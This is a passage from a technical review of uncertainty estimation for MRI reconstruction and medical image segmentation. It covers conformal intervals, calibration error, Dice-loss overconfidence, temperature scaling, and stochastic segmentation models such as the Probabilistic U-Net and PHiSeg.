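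The gap column provides a third check. A sample from the true posterior should have twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, which is a gap of about 3 dB. The control's gap is too small, so its samples varied too little, while the other three gaps are all close to 3 dB. By this rough check, the energy score already produced about the right total spread, with a better mean image. TARP-CvM needed a wider spread partly because its mean image was worse. However, the check covers only the total spread, and a model with the right total can still understate uncertainty for some patients and overstate it for others.

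The calibration was also fragile on MRI. Remy and colleagues trained TARP-CvM with a sampler that took 20 denoising steps. When they used 100 or 500 steps, the model became overconfident again and scored worse on Mira than the control. They attribute this to the model having partly learned to compensate for the errors of a 20-step sampler. On the other two problems, the model stayed calibrated when the number of steps changed. A developer who recalibrates a diffusion model for MRI should therefore test it with the same settings the hospital will use.

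### Correcting intervals with held-out cases

Conformal prediction leaves the trained model alone and corrects its intervals afterwards. In the common "split" version, the developer sets aside n cases with known true values that played no part in training. Suppose that for each case the model gives an estimate μ and a stated uncertainty σ for some quantity z, such as the brightness at one chosen spot. The procedure is short:

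1. For each held-out case, calculate the score sᵢ = |zᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ, which is the error measured in units of the stated uncertainty.
2. Choose the share α of misses to allow, for example 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
3. For a new patient, report the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

If the stated uncertainties are ten times too small, the scores and q are both ten times too large, so the final intervals are still the right size.

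The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Imagine adding the new patient's score, which nobody can calculate, to the n known ones. Suppose the new patient is exchangeable with the held-out patients, meaning that shuffling all n + 1 of them would not change any probabilities. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), and whenever it is, the interval contains the true value. Ties can only help, so

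P(z is in the interval) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Nothing in this argument requires normally distributed errors or a good network. A bad network simply gets wide intervals.

A 90% guarantee needs at least nine held-out cases. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n held-out scores, where k = ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉. Since k cannot exceed n, n must be at least 9. With nine cases, k is 9 and q is the largest score. With eight, k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee. Similarly, 95% coverage needs at least 19 cases and 99% coverage needs at least 99.

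Nine held-out patients is the minimum, but more is better. The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out patients as well as over new patients, and a developer has only one set. With nine patients, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all the scores fall in the lowest 80% of the population's scores, which leaves the actual coverage below 80%. With 999, the actual coverage is usually within two percentage points of 90%.

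Conformal prediction rescales an uncertainty map by a single factor, q, but does not change its pattern. If the map is bright in the wrong places, q must be large enough to cover the pixels where uncertainty is underestimated, which makes the intervals everywhere else needlessly wide. This happened with Monte Carlo dropout in the comparison by Ye and colleagues.

### Adding intervals to a deterministic network

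Giannakopoulos and colleagues used this approach in January 2026 to put an interval around every pixel value reconstructed by VarNet, a standard deterministic network. They froze the trained VarNet and added two U-Nets that take its reconstructed image as input. One estimates how far the true brightness might lie below the reconstructed value, and the other estimates how far above.

The two U-Nets learn by quantile regression. A quantile is a value that a given share of outcomes stays below, so a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. To estimate the quantile at level τ, training minimises the pinball loss between the network's output v and the true brightness z:

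τ(z − v) if z > v, and (1 − τ)(v − z) otherwise

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 19 times as large for a guess that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. It is smallest when 5% of the true values lie above the guess.

In the two-pixel scan, the first pixel is 5 in 80% of patients and 8 in the 20% who have the lesion. Its 5% quantile is therefore 5 and its 95% quantile is 8, so the 90% interval includes the lesion value even though the network returns only one image. If only 3% of patients had the lesion, both quantiles would be 5, and even a perfectly learned 90% interval would exclude the lesion value.

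The data came from fastMRI. For brains, the team trained on 4,469 scans, validated on 689, calibrated on another 689, and tested on 558. For knees, the numbers were 973, 49, 50 and 99. They trained a separate VarNet and a separate pair of U-Nets for each acceleration factor. The U-Nets took about a day to train, and VarNet took two and a half days.

They calibrated the intervals by multiplying both distances by a factor λ. They looked for the smallest λ at which an acceptable share of all pixels in the calibration scans fell outside their intervals, with a safety margin for the limited number of scans. The paper defines α as the share of pixels outside their intervals but sets it to 90%, which literally means that the intervals miss nine pixels in ten. The team presumably meant that 90% of pixels should fall inside.

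The table shows the results for brains. The coverage in the third column is calculated rather than measured. It is what the intervals would have had before correction if the target was 90% and the errors were normally distributed. The interval widths are for T2-weighted images, as a percentage of the brightest value.

| Acceleration factor | Correction factor λ | Implied coverage before correction | Correlation with error | Average interval width |
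|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.31 | 79% | 0.82 | 2.6% |
| 4× | 1.54 | 71% | 0.91 | 4.1% |
| 6× | 1.59 | 70% | 0.92 | 5.0% |
| 8× | 1.74 | 66% | 0.91 | 6.1% |
| 10× | 1.87 | 62% | 0.90 | 7.0% |

The uncorrected intervals were too narrow at every acceleration factor, and more so at higher acceleration. At 10×, they had to be widened by a factor of 1.87. For knees, the widening factors were 1.42 at 4× and 1.68 at 6×. The networks were therefore most overconfident where the reconstructions were worst, although the correlation between their stated uncertainty and the error hardly changed between 4× and 10×. The safety margin probably explains little of this widening. A large margin would have raised the widening factor as the calibration set shrank, but at 6× the factor was 1.63 with half of the scans and 1.58 with a quarter, close to the original 1.59.

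A more likely explanation is that the U-Nets learned from VarNet's reconstructions of the same scans VarNet had trained on, where its errors are unusually small. In one experiment at 8×, Giannakopoulos and colleagues trained VarNet and the U-Nets on different patients and found that the uncertainty maps looked similar. They did not report λ for that experiment, so it is unclear whether using separate patients makes the uncorrected intervals better calibrated.

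They also compared quantile regression with a simpler method, a single U-Net trained to predict the size of the error directly. At 4×, this method's intervals needed almost no correction for brains (a factor of 1.02) and had to be narrowed for knees (0.82). But its correlation with the error was only 0.69 for brains and 0.24 for knees, compared with 0.91 and 0.80 for quantile regression. Its intervals had about the right average width but were often wide where the error was small.

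The smaller training set is a more plausible cause of the poor knee result than the small calibration set of 50 scans, which is the paper's explanation. Calibration multiplies the whole map by one number, so the size of the calibration set cannot affect the correlation.

The team calculated the high correlations after smoothing both the uncertainty and error maps to suppress pixel-level noise. Without smoothing, the correlation for brains fell to 0.39. The maps can thus indicate which region of an image is unreliable, but not which pixel. The main results also do not include coverage on the test scans, so it is unclear how close the corrected intervals came to their target on new patients.

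In the example images, uncertainty was high around several brain lesions and an area of previous surgery. It stayed low around a torn knee meniscus, which VarNet had reconstructed well. When the team added an artificial bright lesion to a brain at 6×, the uncertainty rose there too. These lesions were all visible in the reconstruction. The U-Nets receive only VarNet's finished image, which would contain little evidence of a lesion that VarNet had replaced with convincing healthy tissue. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently wrong reconstruction makes the uncertainty estimates unreliable.

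The design also prevents either distance from exceeding the pixel's reconstructed brightness before calibration. At 4×, the upper end of a brain interval therefore cannot be more than 2.54 times that brightness. If VarNet shows a bright spot as nearly black, the interval cannot contain the true value.

### Bounds on the quality of the whole image

Conformal prediction works for any number that developers can calculate on held-out cases, including a score for the whole image. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) uses it to give a lower bound on a reconstruction's PSNR or SSIM without the reference image. The paper also bounds DISTS, a score based on a neural network's internal features, for which lower values are better. In a comparison of 35 quality scores, DISTS agreed best with radiologists' ratings of noise, contrast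 and artefacts.

VarNet produces one deterministic reconstruction of the scan, and a normalizing flow draws 32 posterior samples, which are plausible images given the same data. The method then calculates the PSNR of VarNet's image against each sample, as if that sample were the truth. To get a lower bound on the true PSNR with 95% coverage, it takes the value that 5% of these scores fall below and lowers it by a correction calculated from held-out scans. If the samples vary a lot, some will differ strongly from VarNet's image, and the bound will be low.

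Wen and colleagues simulated a scan that stops once the bound on DISTS is no higher than 0.16. The scan starts at 16× acceleration and, while the bound is too high, adds data to reach 8×, then 4×, 2× and finally a full scan. On fastMRI knees, the average acceleration was 3.97. Using the same bound for every image would have required 2× throughout. The average is higher with image-specific bounds because the scanner can stop early on images that are easy to reconstruct.

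Stopping a scan early also weakens the guarantee. The bounds were calibrated separately at each acceleration factor and held for 95% of images at each one. Among the images the procedure accepted, the DISTS bound held for only 93.2%, because a scan is more likely to stop when its bound is too optimistic. This drop in coverage is small, and there was none with PSNR as the score, but no theorem limits how large it can be.

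These coverage figures come from splitting 2,188 image slices at random into calibration and test sets. The slices came from about 100 knees, so slices of the same knee usually ended up in both sets. A new patient's images will resemble the calibration images less closely than these test images did.

In a separate experiment, the team calibrated on one central slice from each of 70 knees, at 8× and with a target coverage of 90%, then tested on slices further from the centre. Coverage for PSNR fell below 90% only beyond the seventh slice, and coverage for SSIM and DISTS always stayed above the target. This is encouraging, but switching to a different slice of a knee from the same collection is a mild change compared with switching to a different hospital.

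When a developer bounds several scores separately, the error rates can add up, so four 95% bounds might all hold for as few as 80% of images. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) calibrates the bounds jointly and tests this approach on MRI at 8× acceleration.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over patients. If 5% of patients have a certain lesion, and the intervals contain the truth for only 14% of them but for 94% of the other patients, the overall coverage is still 90%. Remy and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual scan without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Calibrating separately for known groups, such as children or patients with implants, helps somewhat, but each group needs its own held-out cases. It doesn't help patients whose lesion the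 scan has missed, because nobody knows that they belong to a separate group.

A different kind of guarantee applies to individual objects. In *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, Gätzner and Kirschner (2026) collect all images that fit a CT scan's measurements well enough under a forward model of the scanner's physics and noise. They set the threshold for fit by how well each successive reconstruction predicted the next measurement. If the forward model is right, the set contains the true image with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for every object, and this guarantee holds whenever the scan is stopped.

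In MRI, an image's membership in the set depends only on the measurements it would produce, so the set contains images of the patient's brain both with and without any lesion that lies in the null space. Including both is correct but does not help to decide between them. Conformal intervals are narrower because they rely on what was true of earlier patients.

The second weakness is that new cases have to resemble the held-out ones. A new scanner, sampling pattern or patient group can break the exchangeability that the proof assumes, and the intervals don't show when this happens. When Shor and Bronstein moved VarNet to a low-field scanner, its median error rose about 400-fold, and a correction factor from the old scanner would have been meaningless. To recalibrate, a hospital needs fully sampled scans from its own machine, which take the longest to record and may be impossible to obtain for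 moving organs such as the heart.

A guarantee about coverage averaged over pixels can hold even when a lesion is missed. An image of 320 × 320 pixels has 102,400 pixels, so 90% coverage allows the true values of 10,240 pixels to fall outside their intervals, enough to cover about a hundred lesions of 10 × 10 pixels. If the intervals are wrong at all 100 pixels of one such lesion, coverage drops by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

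Even correct pixel intervals cannot be used to determine whether a lesion is present because, like a variance output, they describe each pixel separately. In the two-pixel scan, the intervals of 5 to 8 for the first pixel and 2 to 5 for the second contain both the healthy image and the lesion image. Wen and colleagues similarly object that uncertainty maps in general do not quantify the uncertainty of structures that span many pixels, such as tumours. One solution is to calibrate the quantity that matters to the patient instead of the pixels, as Fischer and colleagues do for clinical measurements.

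## Why segmentation networks overstate their confidence

Unlike a standard reconstruction network, which returns only pixel values, a standard segmentation network attaches a probability to every label. At the edge of the cartilage, for example, it might give a pixel a 97% probability of being cartilage and a 3% probability of being background. These probabilities can be poor estimates of uncertainty, because labels given a 97% probability are often right much less than 97% of the time.

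### Where the probability comes from

The softmax function turns the network's class scores for a pixel, z₁ to z_K, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, the network's confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%.

Nothing in this formula depends on how often the network is right, so whether the probabilities are calibrated depends on the training.

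### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts pixels into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the label the network chose. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are right:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of pixels in bin m and N is the total. The table gives a made-up example with 10,000 pixels in and around an organ.

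| Average confidence | Pixels | Labels that are right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 55% | 5 points | 0.5% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 65% | 15 points | 3.0% |
| 99% | 7,000 | 92% | 7 points | 4.9% |

The ECE is 8.4%. If the image also contains 90,000 pixels of air and distant tissue, which the network correctly labels as background with full confidence, including them lowers the ECE to 0.84%, although the network is just as overconfident around the organ as before.

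Results on real scans show the same effect. In *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation* (Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues, 2019), a network that outlines the prostate had an ECE of 1.9% over the whole scan and 5.7% in a box around the prostate. In *Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026), networks outlined brain metastases, which made up only 0.17% of the voxels in the MRI scans. One network had an ECE of 0.09%, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 41 percentage points in its worst bin.

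Leaving out too much background is also misleading. When Lux and colleagues recalculated ECE using only voxels in the true or the predicted lesion, one network's ECE for kidney tumours on CT rose from 0.3% to 31%. But that region contains every tumour voxel the network missed and none of the background it labelled correctly, so even a perfectly calibrated network would look overconfident there. A box around the organ is fairer because it also includes correctly labelled background.

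In *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025) prefer the average calibration error (ACE), which gives every bin the same weight. In the example above, the ACE is 9.0% without the distant background and 6.8% with it. Its drawback is that a bin with a handful of pixels counts as much as one with thousands.

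Pooling patients can also hide errors. For brain tumours, Barfoot and colleagues' standard network had an ACE of 14.6% when they calculated it for each patient and averaged the results, but 6.0% when they pooled all the voxels first, because overconfidence in one patient cancels underconfidence in another. Jungo and Reyes had already found that common methods were well calibrated over a whole dataset but not for individual patients (*Assessing reliability and challenges of uncertainty estimations for medical image segmentation*, 2019).

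### Training after the labels are right

Cross-entropy, the classic loss for segmentation, is −ln p for each pixel, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss keeps falling even after the network predicts the right label. With two classes, it is 0.127 if the correct class's score leads by 2, and 0.018 if it leads by 4. A network that already labels all its training pixels correctly can therefore lower its loss by doubling every score, which leaves the outlines unchanged.

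On new patients, the doubled scores raise a confidence of 88% to 98%, but the labels are no more accurate. Small training sets make this worse because a large network can fit them almost perfectly. Mehrtash and colleagues, for example, had only 16 patients for training on the prostate. Stopping training earlier would help, but developers often keep the version with the best Dice score on validation scans, which compares finished outlines and does not measure confidence.

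### The effect of the Dice loss

Cross-entropy has trouble with small targets. If metastases fill 0.17% of the voxels, a network that labels everything as background is right 99.83% of the time. Many developers therefore train on the Dice loss, which is 1 − D, where

D = 2 Σ pᵢyᵢ / (Σ pᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

The label yᵢ is 1 for a lesion voxel and 0 for background, and pᵢ is the predicted lesion probability. D is a version of the Dice score that accepts probabilities.

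Lux and colleagues explain why this loss causes overconfidence. Imagine a group of voxels that look identical to the network, of which a share r are lesion. The network has to give all of them the same probability p. In each training step, the lesion voxels push p up and the others push it down, and p settles where the two balance:

- **Cross-entropy:** the upward push is r(1 − p) and the downward push is (1 − r)p. They balance at p = r, which is perfect calibration.
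- **Dice loss:** the pushes are proportional to r(2 − D)p(1 − p) and (1 − r)Dp(1 − p). Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so changing p does not bring them into balance until p reaches 0 or 1.

The two Dice pushes balance when r, the fraction of voxels in the group that are lesion, equals half the Dice score D. If r is greater than D/2, the predicted lesion probability p rises towards 1, and if r is smaller, p falls towards 0. With D at 0.8, a group in which 45% of voxels are lesion therefore ends up with a predicted probability near 100%. Training also hardly corrects confident mistakes, because the factor p(1 − p) is only about 0.001 for a voxel that is wrong with 99.9% confidence.

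Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) had reached the same conclusion in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias* by calculating the expected loss for simple shapes with uncertain borders. In practice the effect can be extreme. When Lux and colleagues trained a network on the Dice loss to find blood vessels in retinal photographs, the average score difference for vessel pixels corresponded to odds of about 10²⁴ to 1, while the network's Dice score was 0.88.

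Many developers now add the two losses together. Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2025) did so for all their segmentation networks when they compared seven ways to segment undersampled knee scans in *Understanding Benefits and Pitfalls of Current Methods*. The sum is a compromise, and on brain metastases, adding cross-entropy reduced the gap in the worst bin from 41 to 32 points.

### One outline per image

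Suppose three experts in ten would include a border pixel in a tumour. A training set usually contains one outline per image, so the pixel's label is 0 or 1. A network trained with cross-entropy can still learn the 30% probability if the training set contains many similar pixels labelled by different experts.

If one expert drew every training outline, the network learns that expert's habits and can become nearly certain about pixels that other experts would dispute. Its ECE may still look good, because the same expert usually drew the test outlines too. Mehrtash and colleagues note that experts disagree more at the top and bottom of the prostate than in the middle.

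*Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation of Imaging Biomarkers* (Senapati, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2020) may show this effect in liver scans of 308 people. Two models designed to reproduce disagreement between experts showed less uncertainty than Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers suggest this was because they had outlines from only one person, but they had no second set to test the idea.

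### Clean training images, degraded images in use

Softmax cannot indicate that an image is unfamiliar, because it always divides 100% probability among the known classes. An artefact can produce a large difference between class scores, and therefore high confidence, as easily as real anatomy can. If the training images are clean, training never penalises the network for being confident about a degraded one.

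Dai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, trained a network on heart scans from 70 people and tested it on 160 images from other people, first clean and then with simulated artefacts. Within 10 pixels of the heart, the expected calibration error was 6.4% on clean images and 24.0% after they added spikes, which are false values in k-space that cover the image with stripes. The anatomy and the correct outlines were the same in both tests.

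Simulated ghosting resembles the aliasing in accelerated reconstructions, but these reconstructions can also contain hallucinations. A hallucination looks like clean anatomy, so nothing in its appearance should lower a segmentation network's confidence. Morshuis and colleagues tested acceleration factors of 8× and above, but they compared the methods by Dice score, not by calibration.

### Temperature scaling and changed losses

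Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides all the scores by one number, the temperature τ, before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / τ)

A developer picks the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out scans. With τ = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. Each voxel's highest-scoring class stays the same, so the outline does not change.

With two classes, the correction also leaves the ranking of pixels by confidence unchanged. A network that is 99% confident in a wrong label and 80% confident in a correct one will still be more confident in the wrong one afterwards. Someone who reviews the least certain 5% of pixels in an image would therefore look at the same pixels as before.

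Barfoot and colleagues compared temperature scaling with changes to the loss, including two versions of a new term that penalises the ACE during training. The hard version assigns each voxel to one confidence bin, and the soft version spreads it over neighbouring bins. The table gives their MRI results for 50 heart and 200 brain tumour test cases. The ACE values are averages over patients.

| Method | Heart: Dice | Heart: ACE | Brain tumour: Dice | Brain tumour: ACE |
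|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice loss + cross-entropy | 0.871 | 13.6% | 0.905 | 14.6% |
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.868 | 13.0% | 0.895 | 14.2% |
| Dice loss + cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 0.871 | 10.2% | 0.905 | 13.5% |
| Added ACE term, hard | 0.870 | 10.1% | 0.905 | 13.2% |
| Added ACE term, soft | 0.864 | 7.3% | 0.888 | 10.2% |

Temperature scaling did about as well as the hard ACE term and needed no retraining. The soft term nearly halved the error for the heart, but it made the outlines slightly worse, and an ACE of 7% to 10% is still substantial. The soft term also had an advantage in this test because it trains on the quantity the table reports, and its effect on the ordinary ECE was smaller. All the test scans came from the same collections as the training scans, so the comparison does not cover new scanners or artefacts.

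Dropping the Dice loss reduced overconfidence surprisingly little, even though cross-entropy should in theory make predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. A likely reason is that the theory assumes the network cannot tell certain voxels apart. A large network can learn to tell nearly all its training voxels apart, and then cross-entropy, like Dice, rewards ever higher confidence.

Class weights are another complication. To cope with small targets, developers often make errors on rare classes count more. If errors on lesion voxels count w times as much, cross-entropy settles at

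p = wr / (wr + 1 − r)

If cross-entropy weights lesion voxels nine times as heavily as background (w = 9), voxels that are lesion 10% of the time get a lesion probability of 50%. Mehrtash and colleagues used such weights and concluded that cross-entropy generally gives better calibration than the Dice loss. For the prostate, however, the expected calibration error (ECE) was higher with weighted cross-entropy (8.1%) than with the Dice loss (5.7%), which the weights may explain.

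Lux and colleagues correct the Dice loss by replacing the factor p(1 − p) in each training step with the size of the error, which is 1 − p for a lesion voxel and p for background. On 251 brain-metastasis scans, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin fell from 41 to 14 points, and the Dice score rose from 0.70 to 0.71. These figures come from the best of ten training runs for each method.

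The repair does not restore exact calibration, because the weights 2 − D and D are still there. Ignoring a small extra term that the method applies near 0 and 1, the two pushes now balance at

p = r(2 − D) / [r(2 − D) + (1 − r)D]

If D is 0.7 and 30% of a group of voxels are lesion, p settles at 44%, which is closer to the true 30% than the 0% that the ordinary Dice loss would give.

### Ensembles and a deliberately weak second network

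An ensemble averages its members' probabilities. If three of five networks give a border pixel a probability of 100% and the other two give it 0%, the average is 60%. Mehrtash and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 networks trained on the Dice loss. For 20 prostate patients, the expected calibration error (ECE) around the organ fell from 5.7% to 2.0%, and the Dice score rose from 0.88 to 0.90. Monte Carlo dropout only reduced the ECE to 5.2%.

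The ensemble also helped to identify bad outlines. Averaging the uncertainty over all the pixels in the predicted organ gave a score that correlated strongly with outline quality. Most of the poor prostate outlines identified this way came from scans with a type of receiver coil missing from the training set. But the score covers only pixels inside the predicted outline, so it can't be used to detect a lesion that all the networks missed.

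As in reconstruction, ensembles fail where their members make the same mistake. Dai and colleagues trained two U-Nets on the same data and found that they still agreed in places where both were wrong. On heart images with simulated motion, the correlation between the two networks' agreement and the true Dice score was only 0.52.

CARD pairs two diffusion models that should fail differently. Both turn a blank label map into an outline in five steps. One has 37 million parameters, and the other has 1.7 million and stops training early. The small network learns the coarse shape of the heart but little detail, so an artefact that breaks up the large network's outline affects the small one less. CARD measures how much the two disagree about each pixel at each step, averages this over the steps, and gives pixels with more disagreement a higher temperature. The correlation with the Dice score was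 0.79.

The table gives the ECE for a standard network without correction, for the same network with temperature scaling, and for CARD.

| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, simulated motion | 9.8% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Heart, simulated ghosting | 11.4% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Heart, simulated spikes | 24.0% | 21.9% | 13.8% |
| Heart, Siemens scanners in another collection | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
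| Prostate, other institutions | 29.0% | 24.9% | 20.0% |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 6.4% to 4.6% on clean heart images. It also reduced the ECE by about two points on images with spikes, where the error was almost four times as large. The temperature is a single number chosen on clean scans, so it cannot adapt to each new image.

CARD adapts better, and only part of its advantage comes from using a diffusion model. With a fixed correction, the same large diffusion network still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18.4% on images with spikes and 33.3% on prostates from other institutions. CARD's ECE on those prostates was lower, at 20.0%, but that is still an average gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

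### From pixel probabilities to a volume

Even perfectly calibrated pixel probabilities do not determine how uncertain a volume is. Suppose an organ has 9,500 pixels that certainly belong to it and 1,000 border pixels with a probability of 0.5 each. The expected size is 10,000 pixels. If the border pixels are independent, like 1,000 coin tosses, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16 pixels

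or 0.16% of the organ. If they are either all in or all out, the true size is 9,500 or 10,500, and the standard deviation is 500 pixels, or 5%.

Real borders probably lie somewhere in between. Blur from missing k-space data can shift a long stretch of border at once, and an expert who draws generously tends to do so all the way round. On the other hand, Bertels and colleagues point out that the outline on one side of a tumour can be independent of the outline on the other side. If the border consists of K equal stretches that vary independently, the standard deviation is 1,000 / (2√K) pixels:

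| Independent stretches of border | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (every pixel separately) | 16 pixels |
| 16 | 125 pixels |
| 4 | 250 pixels |
| 1 (the whole border together) | 500 pixels |

The pixel probabilities are the same in every row, so any pixel-by-pixel calibration test gives the same result for each. Temperature scaling cannot help, because the probabilities are already correct.

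A full description of the uncertainty would give a probability for every possible outline. As Mehrtash and colleagues explain, n uncertain pixels allow 2ⁿ outlines, and multiplying the separate pixel probabilities describes real outlines poorly. Treating pixels separately can also produce implausible shapes. In an example at 32× acceleration, *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) found that applying a cut-off to each pixel's probability gave spatially incoherent outlines.

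The probabilities are still useful for estimating the average volume. If they are calibrated, their sum gives the expected volume, whereas counting only pixels above 50% can bias the estimate. Bertels and colleagues tested this on 43 stroke patients, predicting the final area of dead brain tissue from MRI taken before treatment. With their largest network, trained with cross-entropy, adding up the probabilities overestimated the volume by 0.2 ml on average, while counting pixels above 50% underestimated it by 13.2 ml. To estimate the spread around that average, a model has to output several complete outlines, in which neighbouring pixels can change together.

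## Producing several plausible outlines

*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) uses a row of 21 pixels to show what separate pixel probabilities leave out. The row has two equally likely correct labellings. In both, the first seven pixels belong to the object and the last seven do not, but the middle seven either all belong to it or all lie outside it.

A perfectly calibrated map gives each of the seven middle pixels a probability of 50%. But sampling these pixels independently produces a possible object only if all seven values agree, which happens on average once in 64 tries.

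Monteiro and colleagues trained two models on this problem. The model that treated pixels as independent gave the correct labellings an average log-probability of −4.87, about the same as for guessing seven coin tosses correctly (7 × ln 0.5 = −4.85). The model that let pixels vary together reached −0.93, close to the best possible value of ln 0.5 = −0.69.

Complete outlines are also easier to use. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* that software can pass each outline to the next step of a diagnosis, and that an expert who knows more about the patient can choose among them.

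### Scoring a set of outlines

The Dice score compares two outlines, but testing these models means comparing a set of predicted outlines with a set drawn by experts. Kohl and colleagues used the generalized energy distance (GED), which has since become the standard measure:

GED = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

S and S′ are outlines from the model, Y and Y′ are outlines from the experts, and E is the average over all pairs. The distance d is 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) is the area two outlines share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The first term measures how far the model's outlines are from the experts', and the other two subtract the spread within each set. The GED is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, and it cannot exceed 2.

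Suppose expert A marks 80 pixels as tumour, and expert B marks the same 80 and another 20. The IoU of their outlines is 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.2. The averages normally include each outline paired with itself, as in the formula in *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025). E[d(Y, Y′)] is therefore (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.1.

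| Model's output | 2E[d(S, Y)] | E[d(S, S′)] | GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's outline every time | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 |
| A compromise of 90 pixels every time | 0.211 | 0 | 0.111 |
| A's and B's outlines equally often | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |

No single outline can score below 0.1 here, because its distances to the two experts add up to at least 0.2.

Rahman, Valanarasu and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation using Diffusion Models*, object that the GED rewards variety even when the outlines are poor. Suppose one expert marks a lesion and the other marks nothing, so the distance between them is 1. A model that always returns the first expert's exact outline scores 0.5. A model that returns nothing half the time, and otherwise an outline with an IoU of only 0.3 with the first expert's, gets a better (lower) score of 0.35. The second model deserves some credit for representing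 the disagreement, but its score doesn't show how bad the outline is.

The GED also depends on how many outlines the model draws. With m samples, one in every m pairs compares an outline with itself, so the samples look more alike than they are, which raises the GED. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a GED of 0.209 for a model with 16 samples and 0.182 for the same model with up to 100. The average distance between the model's samples is 0.52, so the self-pairs alone would account for the full difference of about 0.027 (0.52 × (1/16 − 1/100)).

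### Random codes: the Probabilistic U-Net and PHiSeg

The Probabilistic U-Net of 2018 combines a U-Net with a conditional VAE. It produces an outline in five steps:

1. A U-Net processes the image up to its last set of feature maps.
2. A second network, the prior net, calculates a mean and a variance for each of six numbers from the same image.
3. The computer draws six random numbers from these distributions. Together they form the latent code.
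4. It copies each number to every pixel and joins the resulting six uniform maps to the U-Net's last features.
5. Three small layers turn the combined features into class scores for each pixel.

Producing another outline requires repeating only the last three steps. Every pixel receives the same six-number code, so changing one of the numbers can move the whole border outwards.

Training works as it does for PHiRec, the reconstruction model described earlier, except that an expert's outline replaces the reference image and cross-entropy replaces the squared error.

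Kohl and colleagues tested the model on LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 lung CT scans. Four radiologists from a pool of 12 outlined the lesions in each scan. On 1,992 test images, the model had a lower GED than Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and two other methods, whether each method drew 4, 8 or 16 outlines. Most later work uses the same collection, so much of the evidence in this field concerns lung CT, not MRI.

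In *PHiSeg*, Baumgartner, Tezcan and colleagues (2019) found that the Probabilistic U-Net's outlines varied too little. When they trained it on one expert's outlines, it sometimes returned almost the same outline every time. They attribute this to the code joining the network only at the end, where the U-Net's features are already enough for a good outline, so the network can learn to ignore the code.

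PHiSeg closes this bypass by replacing the U-Net's skip connections with random codes, so all information from the image must go through a random draw before it reaches the outline. It draws these codes at five resolutions, from coarse to fine, as PHiRec later did for images.

The main test used prostate MRI from 68 patients, about a fifth of them in the test set. Four radiologists and two non-radiologists had outlined two zones of the prostate. PHiSeg's GED was 0.086, compared with 0.132 for the Probabilistic U-Net and 0.161 for a version of PHiSeg with codes at only one resolution. On lung CT the improvement was much smaller, from 0.239 to 0.225.

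When Baumgartner and colleagues trained PHiSeg on one annotator's prostate outlines and tested it against those of all six, its GED rose to 0.204. A model can learn something about ambiguous borders from a single annotator, who will draw similar borders differently in different patients, but the training data don't include how other people would have drawn them.

### Shared random numbers: Stochastic Segmentation Networks

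Monteiro and colleagues left out the latent code and placed a normal distribution directly over the class scores of all pixels. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how each pair of scores varies together. For an image of 128 × 128 pixels with one score each, Σ has 268 million entries, too many for a network to output. They therefore used a low-rank approximation:

Σ = PPᵀ + D

D holds a separate variance for each score, and P has only ten columns. The network calculates P, D and the mean scores μ in one pass, and the computer then draws as many sets of scores η as it needs:

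η = μ + Pa + √D b

The vector a contains ten random numbers that all pixels share, and b contains one for each pixel. If a column of P is large along the whole border, the matching number in a moves the whole border at once. The method works with any segmentation network because only the last layer has to change.

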